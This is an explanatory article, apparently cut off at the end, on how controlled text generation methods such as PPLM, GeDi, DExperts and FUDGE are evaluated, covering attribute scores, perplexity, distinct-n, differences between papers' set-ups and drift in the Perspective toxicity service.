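# Attribute accuracy, perplexity and distinct-n: how controllable text generation is evaluated

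## What do steered language models do, and which three numbers judge them?

Controlled text generation is the task of producing text that has a chosen attribute, such as a topic, a positive sentiment or the absence of toxicity. One approach leaves a pretrained language model's parameters unchanged and intervenes only while it generates text. Four such methods, PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE, appeared between 2019 and 2021. Their main test model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model being steered is called the *base model*.

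Researchers usually compare these methods by three numbers, each of which can mislead in a different way. The attribute score is the share of outputs that have the wanted attribute. Perplexity measures how predictable the text is to a language model, and in most papers it serves as a measure of fluency. Distinct-n measures how many different word sequences the outputs contain, and is used as a proxy for diversity.

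### From probabilities to text

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example of a sentence about the water of Walden Pond being "so beautifully ...", where *blue*, *green* and *clear* are likely continuations and *refrigerator* is not. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the ones before it:

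$$P(x_1 \dots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

The network does not produce probabilities directly. It first computes a raw score for each token, the *logit* $z$, and a function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to one token's logit multiplies that token's probability by $e^c$, before the division that makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding to logits is therefore the same as multiplying probabilities, and several of the steering rules below come in both forms.

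A decoding method chooses each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial texts and looks for a continuation with a high total probability. Pure sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. None of these works well for open-ended writing. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* by giving GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search over 32 candidates, the continuation soon became the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, repeated over and over. With pure sampling, the unicorns became cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and the text became incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of tokens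 are each improbable but together carry enough probability to derail a long text.

The usual remedy is to cut off the tail before sampling. *Top-k sampling* keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, used $k = 10$ to write stories, reasoning that completely random sampling can introduce very unlikely words and that the model was not trained on such mistakes. A fixed $k$ fits some contexts badly, because the number of words that could reasonably come next varies from one to hundreds. Holtzman and colleagues proposed *nucleus sampling*, or top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Top-k with $k = 2$ keeps the first two. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps three,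 because the first two add up to only 0.8. If the first token had a probability of 0.95, nucleus sampling would keep only that token.

Another adjustment, *temperature*, divides all the logits by a number $t$ before the softmax. A $t$ below one makes probable tokens even more probable.

### The aim of steering

Steering a language model towards an attribute $a$ should produce text that has the attribute and change nothing else. Yang and Klein (2021) write in *FUDGE* that, while generating according to $a$, the base model's distribution "should be left otherwise intact". Their example is a translation system steered towards formal English, where formal sentences are pointless if they lose the meaning of the Spanish original.

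Probability theory gives this goal an exact form. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the base model produces text $x$, and $p(a \mid x)$ for the probability that $x$ has the attribute. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(a \mid x)\, p(x)$$

where the sign $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling, so that everything adds up to one". This is the *exact conditional distribution*. If every text either has the attribute or lacks it, the formula removes the texts that lack it and leaves the relative odds of the others untouched. A base model that is twice as likely to write one cheerful restaurant review as another should still be twice as likely to do so after someone steers it towards cheerfulness.

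A simple way to sample from this distribution is to let the base model write and discard every text that lacks the attribute. Yang and Klein mention this method, called rejection sampling, but set it aside as potentially very inefficient. If one text in a thousand has the attribute, the model must write a thousand drafts on average to produce one usable text, and some attributes are far rarer. In one of Yang and Klein's tests, the system receives the first line of a Shakespeare couplet and must supply a second line that has the right metre and rhyme and ends a sentence. Unsteered GPT-2 Medium had a success rate of zero over 154 couplets. Steering methods are meant to approximate $p(x \mid a)$ without relying on the base model to produce the attribute by chance.

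### Four steering rules

PPLM, the oldest of the four, works inside the network. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, start from the fact that a transformer stores activations for the text so far, its keys and values, and consults them whenever it predicts the next token. Call this store $H$. A small attribute model estimates how well the text matches the attribute; it can be a list of topic words or a classifier with a single layer. At each step PPLM computes the direction in which a change $\Delta H$ to the stored activations would most increase the log-probability of the attribute, and moves a little that way:

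$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha \, \frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ controls how much the gradient's length affects the update. After three to ten updates, the model computes a new next-token distribution from the altered activations, and PPLM samples from it with top-k sampling ($k = 10$). Dathathri and colleagues warn that, without restraints, the procedure quickly drifts into unrealistic text that satisfies the attribute model. They therefore penalize the KL divergence between the altered and unaltered next-token distributions, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero when they are equal. They also draw the final token from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the altered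 one. PPLM is not *weighted decoding* in the strict sense, which means changing the base model's next-token probabilities directly, because its main intervention happens in the activations. Dathathri and colleagues used a weighted-decoding system as one of their baselines.

FUDGE is weighted decoding in close to its textbook form. Yang and Klein apply Bayes' rule one token at a time:

$$P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_1 \dots x_i)\; P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

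The first factor comes from a separate classifier, which takes an unfinished text and estimates the chance that the *finished* text will have the attribute. The second is the base model's prediction. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut each labelled example at many points and give every fragment the label of the whole text. A sample on the topic of space shows the benefit of looking ahead. It contains the phrase "mysterious ship", and although *ship* is not on the list of space words, the phrase leads naturally to *Earth*, which is. If the classifier were perfect and every token were considered, the product of these steps would be exactly $p(x \mid a)$. In practice the classifier is a learned approximation, Yang and Klein score only the base model's 200 most probable candidates at each step, and they too sample with $k = 10$.

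In an invented example, the base model gives three words that could follow "The film was" these probabilities: *long* 0.5, *dull* 0.3 and *lovely* 0.2. The classifier puts the chance that the review will end up positive at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. Multiplying the two numbers for each word gives 0.25, 0.03 and 0.18, which become 0.54, 0.07 and 0.39 when rescaled to sum to 1. The probability of *dull* falls from 0.3 to 0.07, but *long* is still the most likely word because a review that begins that way may still turn out positive.

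GeDi gets its classifier from a second language model. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, train a smaller model on texts that each begin with a label, so that it can predict the next token under the wanted label $c$ or under its opposite $\bar{c}$. Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into the probability that a text belongs to the wanted class, and that probability reweights the base model:

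$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{\sum_{c' \in \{c, \bar{c}\}} P(c')\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c')} \qquad P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto P_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(c \mid x_t, x_{<t})^{\omega}$$

This is faster than using an ordinary classifier, which would have to run once for every candidate token, because two passes of the labelled model cover the entire vocabulary. Comparing the two labels also cancels whatever they have in common. For example, a model that learned sentiment from film reviews raises the probability of *cinematic* under both labels, so the word gets no boost. Krause and colleagues set the exponent $\omega$ above one to push harder towards the class. In the film example, $\omega = 2$ would lift *lovely* to 0.56 and drop *long* to 0.43, further than Bayes' rule alone would move them. They also adjust the class probability for the length of the text and filter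 out tokens with a low class probability, as long as enough total probability remains. They decode greedily with a repetition penalty, so the samples vary only if the prompts do.

DExperts dispenses with an explicit classifier. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tune one copy of GPT-2 on text with the desired attribute, the expert, and another on text with the undesired one, the anti-expert. They then add the difference between the two sets of logits to the base model's:

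$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P^{+}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^{-}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For detoxification, the anti-expert was trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$ for this task, so if the expert assigns a token three times the probability that the anti-expert does, the token's base probability is multiplied by nine before rescaling. They truncate the base model's distribution to its nucleus before applying the experts, so the experts can change the relative probabilities of plausible tokens but cannot restore an implausible one.

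### Why one number is not enough

Three of these rules have a parameter that sets the strength of control: the step size in PPLM, $\omega$ in GeDi, and $\alpha$ in DExperts. Yang and Klein note that FUDGE could have one too, but they don't use it because it departs from Bayes' rule. Raising the parameter tends to increase the share of texts with the attribute, so judging by that share alone would favor the most extreme setting.

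At extreme settings, a system steered to write about space can repeat *planet*, *orbit* and *galaxy* until it reaches the length limit. For this reason, Yang and Klein chose not to measure success by counting topic words. Their simple baseline, which adds a fixed amount to the logit of every word on the topic list, often did end up repeating the list. So evaluation also needs a second number that measures whether the text reads like language.

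A system that must avoid toxicity can do well on both attribute accuracy and perplexity by answering every prompt with "Thank you, that is a good question." The sentence is harmless and fluent, but the system is useless. Detecting this failure requires measuring diversity across many outputs. Diversity is also an unsafe target on its own. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) observe in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that researchers rarely use diversity measures by themselves, since greater variety can reduce quality.

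### The attribute score

The attribute score over $N$ outputs is an average of judgements:

$$A = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} s(x_j)$$

Here $s(x_j)$ is 1 if output $x_j$ has the attribute, 0 if it does not, or a value in between. Papers differ in how they assign this score. For the couplets, Yang and Klein wrote a rule-based checker for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. Liu and colleagues used an automatic sentiment classifier and reported the average percentage of positive texts among 25 continuations of each prompt. Dathathri and colleagues also used human judges. Three annotators compared each pair of samples, and a majority vote decided which of the two, if either, was on topic.

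### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})\right)$$

The probabilities $q$ come from an *evaluator model*, which is often a different model from the same family as the base model. For instance, Dathathri and colleagues scored text from GPT-2 with its predecessor GPT, and Liu and colleagues scored text from GPT-2 Large with the larger GPT-2 XL.

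Two invented outputs, "the food was good" and "the food was purple", show how the formula works. Each word counts as one token, and the evaluator model gives *the* a probability of 1/4, *food* 1/8, *was* 1/2 and *good* 1/4. The product is 1/256, and its fourth root, the typical probability per word, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, so the sentence is as unpredictable as a series of choices among four equally likely words. If *purple* has a probability of 1/1,024 in the same position as *good*, the product falls to 1/65,536, the fourth root falls to 1/16 and the perplexity rises to 16. The mean perplexity of the two outputs is 10, but treating all eight words as one text gives 8, which is a small example of how papers compute the measures differently.

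Perplexity came out of speech-recognition research in the 1970s as a way to compare models on the same human-written text, rather than to grade text written by machines. Noah Smith's course notes, *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, explain that a good language model assigns high probability to real sentences that were not in its training data, so the standard test is to compute its perplexity on a set of such sentences. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, by Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM, applied cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity, to a model that predicts each word from the two before it. They arrived at an upper bound of 1.75 bits per character of English, equivalent to a perplexity of about 3.4 per character, and hoped it would be the first in a series of progressively lower bounds.

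Evaluations of steering use perplexity to compare texts under a fixed evaluator model, rather than to compare models on a fixed text. The formula is the same, but a low value now counts in favour of the text instead of the model. Dathathri and colleagues call perplexity an automated measure of fluency, but add that others have questioned how well it works for open-ended text.

### Distinct-n

Distinct-n, or Dist-n, is a count of variety. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words in a row, and the measure is

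$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in the outputs}}{\text{total number of words in the outputs}}$$

The *pool* is the set of outputs whose words and word pairs are counted. The two sentences about food form a pool of eight words, five of them different (*the*, *food*, *was*, *good*, *purple*), so distinct-1 is 5/8, or 0.625. The word pairs *the food* and *food was* occur in both sentences, and *was good* and *was purple* occur in one each. Distinct-2 divides these four different pairs by the eight words, which gives 4/8, or 0.5.

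Suppose that somebody steers this system towards positive reviews and it responds by writing "the food was good" both times. A human judge who finds *good* positive and *purple* not would produce these scores:

| Outputs | Attribute score | Mean perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the food was good", "the food was purple" | 50% | 10 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| "the food was good", twice | 100% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

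By the first two measures the steered system is better on every count. Only distinct-n has fallen.

Repeated safe answers are the very problem for which the measure came into use. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, were working on dialogue systems that learn to reply from examples. Their baseline, trained on film subtitles, gave "I don't know" as its top answer to "What are you doing?", to "What is your name?" and to "How old are you?". Four stock phrases, among them "Oh my god", made up 32 per cent of all its replies. Li and colleagues traced the dullness at least partly to the objective. A system that picks the most probable reply to a message will favour phrases that are common everywhere, because any specific answer is rare by comparison. They changed the objective so that a reply $T$ to a message $S$ loses points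 for being probable regardless of the message:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_{T} \big\{ \log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T) \big\}$$

To show that the replies had become more varied, they counted the different single words and word pairs and divided each count by the number of words generated, so that long replies would gain no advantage. Celikyilmaz and colleagues explain that this measure generalises the type-token ratio, an older statistic from linguistics that divides the number of different words in a text by its length. On the subtitle data, distinct-1 rose from the baseline's 0.0056 to 0.0184, and distinct-2 rose from 0.0136 (about 14 different word pairs per thousand words) to 0.066.

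Li and colleagues left perplexity out of the same evaluation. They reasoned that it was unlikely to be a useful measure of a method meant to move away from the standard model's behaviour. PPLM, DExperts and FUDGE also move a model away from its standard behaviour, but the papers that introduced them report both perplexity and distinct-n.

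## Can the numbers in different papers be compared?

The papers that introduced PPLM, FUDGE, DExperts and GeDi used different tests. The PPLM and FUDGE tests are the most similar, because Yang and Klein largely followed Dathathri and colleagues' topic test when they evaluated FUDGE. Liu and colleagues changed almost every setting for DExperts, and Krause and colleagues evaluated GeDi's steered text with human ratings instead of perplexity and distinct-n. The table shows one main experiment from each paper. The DExperts experiment used Perspective, a commercial service that rates how toxic a text is.

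| | PPLM, topics | FUDGE, topics | DExperts, toxicity | GeDi, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
| Prompts | 20 short openings for each of 7 topics; 420 outputs | 20 short openings for each of 7 topics; 420 outputs | 10,000 non-toxic prompts; 25 outputs each | Openings of toxic comments; 100 outputs |
| Output length | About 80 tokens, going by FUDGE's matching set-up | 80 tokens | Up to 20 tokens | 256 tokens in the speed test |
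| Decoding | Top-k, k = 10 | Top-k, k = 10 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Greedy, repetition penalty 1.2 |
| Attribute judge | Human annotators | Count of related topic words; crowd workers | Perspective; crowd workers | Human raters |
| Evaluator model | GPT | GPT, with Transformer-XL as a check | GPT-2 XL | None |
| Distinct-n pool | 60 outputs per topic | 60 outputs per topic | 25 outputs per prompt | None |
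| Human evaluation | Fluency from 1 to 5; paired comparison on topic | Fluency from 1 to 5; paired comparison on topic | Paired comparison on toxicity, fluency and relevance to the prompt | Toxicity from 1 to 3; linguistic quality from 1 to 4 |

These choices matter a great deal, as the scores of GPT-2 without any steering make clear. Three of the papers report them as a baseline:

| Test of unsteered GPT-2 | Evaluator model | Mean perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
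|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM, topics | GPT | 39.85 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| PPLM, sentiment | GPT | 42.1 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| FUDGE, topics | GPT | 37.1 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| FUDGE, couplets | GPT | 44.3 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| DExperts, toxicity | GPT-2 XL | 25.45 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| DExperts, sentiment | GPT-2 XL | 29.28 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without any steering, perplexity ranges from 25 to 44 and distinct-1 from 0.35 to 0.58. The DExperts rows differ from the others in base model, evaluator model, prompts, decoding, output length and pool size, so we cannot tell from the table how much each difference contributes. The two topic tests share most of their settings, and their results agree fairly well.

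Comparing numbers from different papers can therefore mislead. DExperts has a perplexity of 32.41 in its toxicity test and PPLM has 43.62 in its topic test, which makes DExperts look more fluent. But steering raised perplexity over the unsteered baseline by 27 per cent in the DExperts test and by only 9 per cent in the PPLM test. These percentages are not comparable either, since avoiding toxicity and writing about space are different tasks. Liu and colleagues ran both methods on the same task and found almost equal perplexities, 32.41 for DExperts and 32.58 for PPLM. Even that comparison is imperfect, because they tested PPLM on only 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts, as it needed 25 seconds for each continuation, and it hardly reduced toxicity.

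Changing the evaluator model can reverse a ranking. Yang and Klein measured the perplexity of their topic outputs with GPT and again with Transformer-XL, another language model. FUDGE had lower perplexity than PPLM under GPT (40.7 against 43.1) but higher perplexity under Transformer-XL (42.8 against 38.7). No fixed factor converts one evaluator's scores to the other's. Switching from GPT to Transformer-XL lowered the unsteered model's perplexity slightly on topics, from 37.1 to 34.1, but almost doubled it on couplets, from 44.3 to 84.8.

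Attribute scores are even harder to compare across papers. Yang and Klein's automatic results give PPLM a topic success of 0.48, which is the average number of different words per output from a list of related words that the steering methods did not receive. In Dathathri and colleagues' own evaluation, human judges found 46.9 per cent of PPLM's outputs on topic. The two figures are close, but they measure different things, so one does not replicate the other. The DExperts paper's toxicity figure of 0.52 for unsteered GPT-2 is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If each continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a chance of only 2.9 per cent would produce that figure, because $1 - 0.971^{25} \approx 0.52$.

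Human ratings from different papers don't share a common scale. For their topic test, Yang and Klein scored PPLM outputs that its developers had provided, using the version without reranking. The full version draws several candidates, discards those with low average distinct-n, and keeps the one its attribute model rates highest. The automatic scores for the version without reranking hardly differ between Yang and Klein's paper and the earlier one by Dathathri and colleagues: perplexity is 43.62 in one and 43.1 in the other, and distinct-2 is 0.78 in both. Yet its average fluency on a five-point scale is 3.39 in the earlier paper, where the raters were professional annotators, and 4.05 in Yang and Klein's, where they were crowd workers. Ratings also varied within the earlier paper, where the full version received 3.52, 3.61 and 3.87 for fluency in three rounds of topic evaluation, each with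 different competitors. A gap of a few tenths between ratings from separate rounds is therefore weak evidence that one system writes better than another.

### Where GeDi's perplexity and distinct-n come from

Krause and colleagues relied mainly on human raters. For sentiment, they used the openings of 50 book chapters as prompts, and annotators rated how positive the continuations were and how much they resembled a book. The annotators also noted whether the text looked like a film review or an Amazon review, since a system that learned sentiment from reviews might write more of them. For toxicity, they took openings from toxic comments and kept those that were hard for a classifier to label. For four news topics, raters judged the relevance and linguistic quality of 100 outputs per topic. Krause and colleagues also used an automatic classifier to measure how often the text matched its intended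 topic, which helped them choose the training settings. The paper uses perplexity to evaluate the small guiding models.

GeDi's token filter concentrates probability on the tokens that remain. Krause and colleagues expected this to improve quality and reduce diversity, so they used greedy decoding for every system, including unsteered GPT-2. Greedy decoding produces the same continuation each time it is run on a prompt, which would have made distinct-n useless on repeated runs. Twenty-five continuations of one prompt would have a distinct-1 of at most 1/25, or 0.04.

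Greedy decoding also tends to get stuck in loops, so every system in the GeDi paper used a repetition penalty. The penalty first shifts the logits so that the largest is 10, then divides the logit of every token already in the text by 1.2. If the most likely next token has already appeared, its logit falls from 10 to 8.33, and its odds relative to a token that has not appeared fall by a factor of $e^{1.67}$, or about 5.3.

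The attribute score, perplexity and distinct-n usually reported for GeDi come from later papers that ran it again. Liu and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 Large instead of GPT-2 XL and sampled 25 continuations per prompt, but kept the penalty of 1.2 on words already used. Their settings for PPLM list a penalty of 1, which has no effect. In their toxicity test, GeDi had both the highest perplexity of any system, 60.03, and the highest distinct-1, 0.62. The penalty would push both numbers up. Without a run in which GeDi has no penalty, or every system has one, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from GeDi's steering rule.

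### What an average perplexity hides

There are two common ways to average perplexity over $N$ outputs. One takes the perplexity of each text and then the ordinary mean. The other averages the log-probabilities over all tokens before exponentiating, so that a text with $n_j$ tokens counts in proportion to its length:

$$\text{mean per text} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{PPL}(x_j) \qquad\quad \text{token-weighted} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_j n_j \log \mathrm{PPL}(x_j)}{\sum_j n_j}\right)$$

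The food review example gave 10 by the first method and 8 by the second. The difference becomes large when one text has a far higher perplexity than the rest. If 99 outputs have a perplexity of 30 and one has a perplexity of 10,000, all of the same length, the mean per text is about 130, more than four times the typical value. The token-weighted figure is about 32, because averaging logarithms reduces the outlier's effect.

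PPLM's sentiment results in the DExperts paper seem to be an example of this. Its mean perplexity was 142 for positive steering and 182 for negative steering, against 29 for unsteered GPT-2. Liu and colleagues attribute the high means to occasional outputs with extremely high perplexity. A few such outputs would be enough. If 99 per cent of the positive outputs had scored exactly as well as the unsteered model, the remaining 1 per cent would need to average about 11,300 to bring the mean to 142. A user might see nothing wrong in ten of PPLM's outputs but would probably find some gibberish in a thousand. Readers cannot tell this from the mean alone, because a system whose every output was somewhat worse could have the same mean.

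Standard deviations help show when a difference in mean perplexity is too small to trust. Dathathri and colleagues report a perplexity of 39.85 ± 35.9 for unsteered GPT-2 on topics. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so a spread almost as large as the mean suggests a long tail of high values. PPLM without reranking scored 43.62 ± 26.8 on the same test, which is 3.8 higher. If the 420 outputs from each system were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.2, so chance could plausibly account for it. The outputs are not quite independent, since groups of them share a prompt. Liu and colleagues' main results give means without standard deviations.

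The most extreme average is in Yang and Klein's check with Transformer-XL. Their simple baseline, which tended to repeat its topic list, had a mean perplexity of 33.8 under GPT and 7,802.4 under Transformer-XL, while the other four systems stayed between 27.7 and 42.8. A mean of 7,802 is not a good estimate of a typical output's perplexity. The median and the share of outputs above some high threshold would be more informative.

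More recent evaluation software makes the choice explicit. Inspect, a toolkit from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides one perplexity weighted by token and another that gives every text equal weight by taking the geometric mean. Both average logarithms, so outliers affect them less than they affect the ordinary mean. This helps when describing typical text but makes rare breakdowns harder to detect.

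### What the evaluation code computes

Papers usually define their measures in a sentence or two, leaving the remaining details to the code. FUDGE's evaluation code computes perplexity differently for couplets and topics, although Yang and Klein's paper describes the two measures as identical. The couplet script gives the evaluator model the first line as context and scores only the tokens of the second. The topic script passes each saved output to the evaluator as one string, with no prompt as separate context. This affects the scores because the first words of a text are hard to predict without context. FUDGE's perplexities of 40.7 on topics and 70.9 on couplets therefore differ in definition as well as in task.

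Both scripts take the ordinary mean of the perplexities of individual texts, without excluding extreme values. Dropping texts above some limit could give a much lower mean for the same outputs, so a paper that uses a cut-off needs to state the cut-off and the number of texts it removes.

To compute distinct-n, the scripts split the text at spaces and leave capitals and punctuation unchanged, so they count *ship*, *Ship* and *ship* with a comma attached as three different words. The topic script's function for counting topic words, however, converts text to lower case and strips punctuation. The topic script computes distinct-n separately for each topic and averages the results, while the couplet script pools all the completions.

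Both scripts follow the usual definition and divide by the number of words. A ten-word line contains only eight triples, so its distinct-3 is at most 0.8, even if no triple repeats. This helps explain why Shakespeare's lines score only 0.79 on the couplet test. A script that divided by the number of triples would give a line without repeats a score of 1. The difference is serious in a 20-token continuation, but it shrinks as texts get longer and is easy to overlook in an 80-token passage.

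Even the numbers in a single row of a results table may describe different sets of outputs. By default, Pozzobon's (2023) evaluation script for Goodtriever, a later detoxification method, uses GPT-2 XL to compute perplexity on a sample of 1,000 prompts from each toxicity condition. It passes the full set of outputs to the functions for toxicity and distinct-n. The explanatory note in the same file gives the default as no sampling, so anyone who relied on it would misreport how many texts were used to compute perplexity.

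### Toxicity scores change with the service

A researcher can download GPT-2 XL and obtain the same probabilities years later, but Perspective runs on its provider's computers, and the provider can replace the model behind it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues reported that rescoring the same texts after Perspective had changed gave different results and a different ranking of models.

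This makes it unreliable to copy scores from earlier papers, which is a common shortcut. A new paper on detoxification may copy the rows for GPT-2, GeDi and DExperts from Liu and colleagues, score only its own outputs and put them all in one table. If the scoring service has become more lenient in the meantime, the new method gains an unfair advantage. Liu and colleagues avoided this by generating new text with PPLM and GeDi and scoring it alongside their own. The code release for DExperts includes the prompts and the continuations from every model in the paper, so later researchers can score old and new texts together without running the old systems again.

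Rescoring solves only part of the problem, because Liu and colleagues also used Perspective to build one of the baselines. They selected the least toxic 2 per cent of a large web corpus with it, then trained GPT-2 further on that selection. Anyone who followed the same recipe after Perspective changed would select different documents and end up with a different model.

Scoring the base model's saved continuations again can help test whether old rows still apply. In the DExperts paper, the most toxic of 25 continuations from unsteered GPT-2 scored 0.527 on average. A clearly different result on the same continuations would show that the scoring has changed. A matching result would be weaker evidence that it hasn't, because an update may not affect all texts equally. Liu and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in texts that mention minority groups. If the provider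 fixed this, a method that had lowered its score mainly by avoiding such mentions would lose part of its lead, even if GPT-2's average stayed the same.

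## Does a high attribute score show that the attribute was achieved?

Perspective's scores can change over time, but even a method with stable scores can misclassify text. Evaluations of steering use classifiers, hand-written rules, word lists and human raters to decide whether a text has an attribute, and each produces different kinds of errors.

Perspective counts language as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that a text is toxic. A text that scores 0.7 is therefore rated more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but it is not necessarily more offensive, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*.

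Welbl and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both sample 25 continuations per prompt and report two measures. The average maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. DExperts, with experts as large as the base model, lowered the average maximum toxicity from 0.527 to 0.314 and the toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128.

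Both measures depend on the worst of 25 texts, so even rare mistakes by the classifier can raise the scores. If it wrongly flagged one harmless text in 200, a hypothetical rate, a system that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of $1 - 0.995^{25} \approx 0.12$, close to the DExperts result. Such mistakes make differences between very low scores hard to interpret.

Classifiers are more likely to misjudge short outputs. A limit of 20 tokens can cut a longer word down to "ass", which may be enough to trigger a toxicity classifier. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective's scores tend to agree better with human ratings on longer continuations.

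### PPLM's annotators against its classifier

Dathathri and colleagues measured sentiment control with human annotators and with a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews. The systems continued 15 openings, such as "The potato" and "The lake", in a positive or negative direction. The table shows how many outputs had the intended sentiment.

| System | Human annotators | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
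| Unsteered GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% |
| Unsteered GPT-2, best of several samples | 41.5% | 62.2% |
| Weighted decoding | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| PPLM without reranking | 39.6% | 64.4% |
| PPLM with reranking | 73.7% | 78.8% |
| CTRL | 76.7% | 96.6% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned by reinforcement learning | 13.3% | 77.8% |

CTRL is a large language model trained with codes that specify the kind of text to write. The last system is a version of GPT-2 that other researchers fine-tuned to write text that people find positive, so it was tested only on the positive half.

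The classifier could have given unsteered GPT-2 its much higher score without misclassifying any text. Suppose it must label every text either positive or negative, and labels a share $p$ of GPT-2's outputs positive. The success rate is then $p$ when the target is positive and $1-p$ when it is negative, so the average is 50 per cent regardless of the texts. The observed 52.2 per cent is close to this chance level. The annotators could also answer "neither". They judged 34.8 per cent of the outputs negative and 3.7 per cent positive, which averages 19.3 per cent and suggests that most of the texts were neutral.

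The classifier's scores span a narrower range than the annotators' ratings. PPLM with reranking gains 27 points over GPT-2 when scored by the classifier and 54 when scored by the annotators, so the human ratings here are stronger evidence that steering works.

The result for the model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning is harder to explain. Its classifier score almost equals that of PPLM with reranking, but the annotators gave it the lowest score in the table, 13.3 per cent. The paper's supplementary table gives a human score of 26.7 per cent instead. The lower figure may come from averaging in a zero for the negative half of the test, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even the higher figure is 51 points below the classifier score. It corresponds to 12 successes out of 45 outputs, while the classifier counted 35, so the classifier must have accepted at least 23 of the 33 texts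 that the annotators did not.

Part of this gap may come from the paired comparisons in the human test. Annotators could answer "both", but they could also prefer a glowing text to a mildly positive one that a classifier, scoring it alone, would count as positive. The human percentages are therefore not simply the share of texts that people would call positive or negative. The fine-tuned model was compared only with PPLM with reranking, which scored 84.4 per cent in that comparison. But the strength of the opponent can't be the whole explanation, because PPLM with reranking scored 70.0 per cent against CTRL, a strong opponent, and only 61.1 per cent against weighted decoding, a weak one.

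Dathathri and colleagues gave CTRL the code for reviews and a rating of 5 or 1, so its outputs probably resembled the reviews used to train the sentiment classifier. This resemblance could also explain CTRL's score of 96.6 per cent.

### When steering and judge learn from the same labels

A classifier learns whatever cues predict its labels. In film reviews, the word *masterpiece* often signals approval. If the steering signal and the evaluation classifier both learn this from similar reviews, steering makes *masterpiece* more likely and the classifier gives text containing it a higher score. Asked for something positive about roads, the system might write "The potholes are a masterpiece of neglect", and the classifier might label the sentence positive although it is a complaint.

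Such overlap occurs in several of the experiments. Liu and colleagues trained the sentiment experts for DExperts on SST-5, a collection of film reviews rated from 1 to 5, and judged the outputs with a classifier also trained on SST-5. Dathathri and colleagues used SST-5 for steering and IMDB for judging, which are different datasets but both contain film reviews. For toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained the DExperts models on comments from a competition run by Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective.

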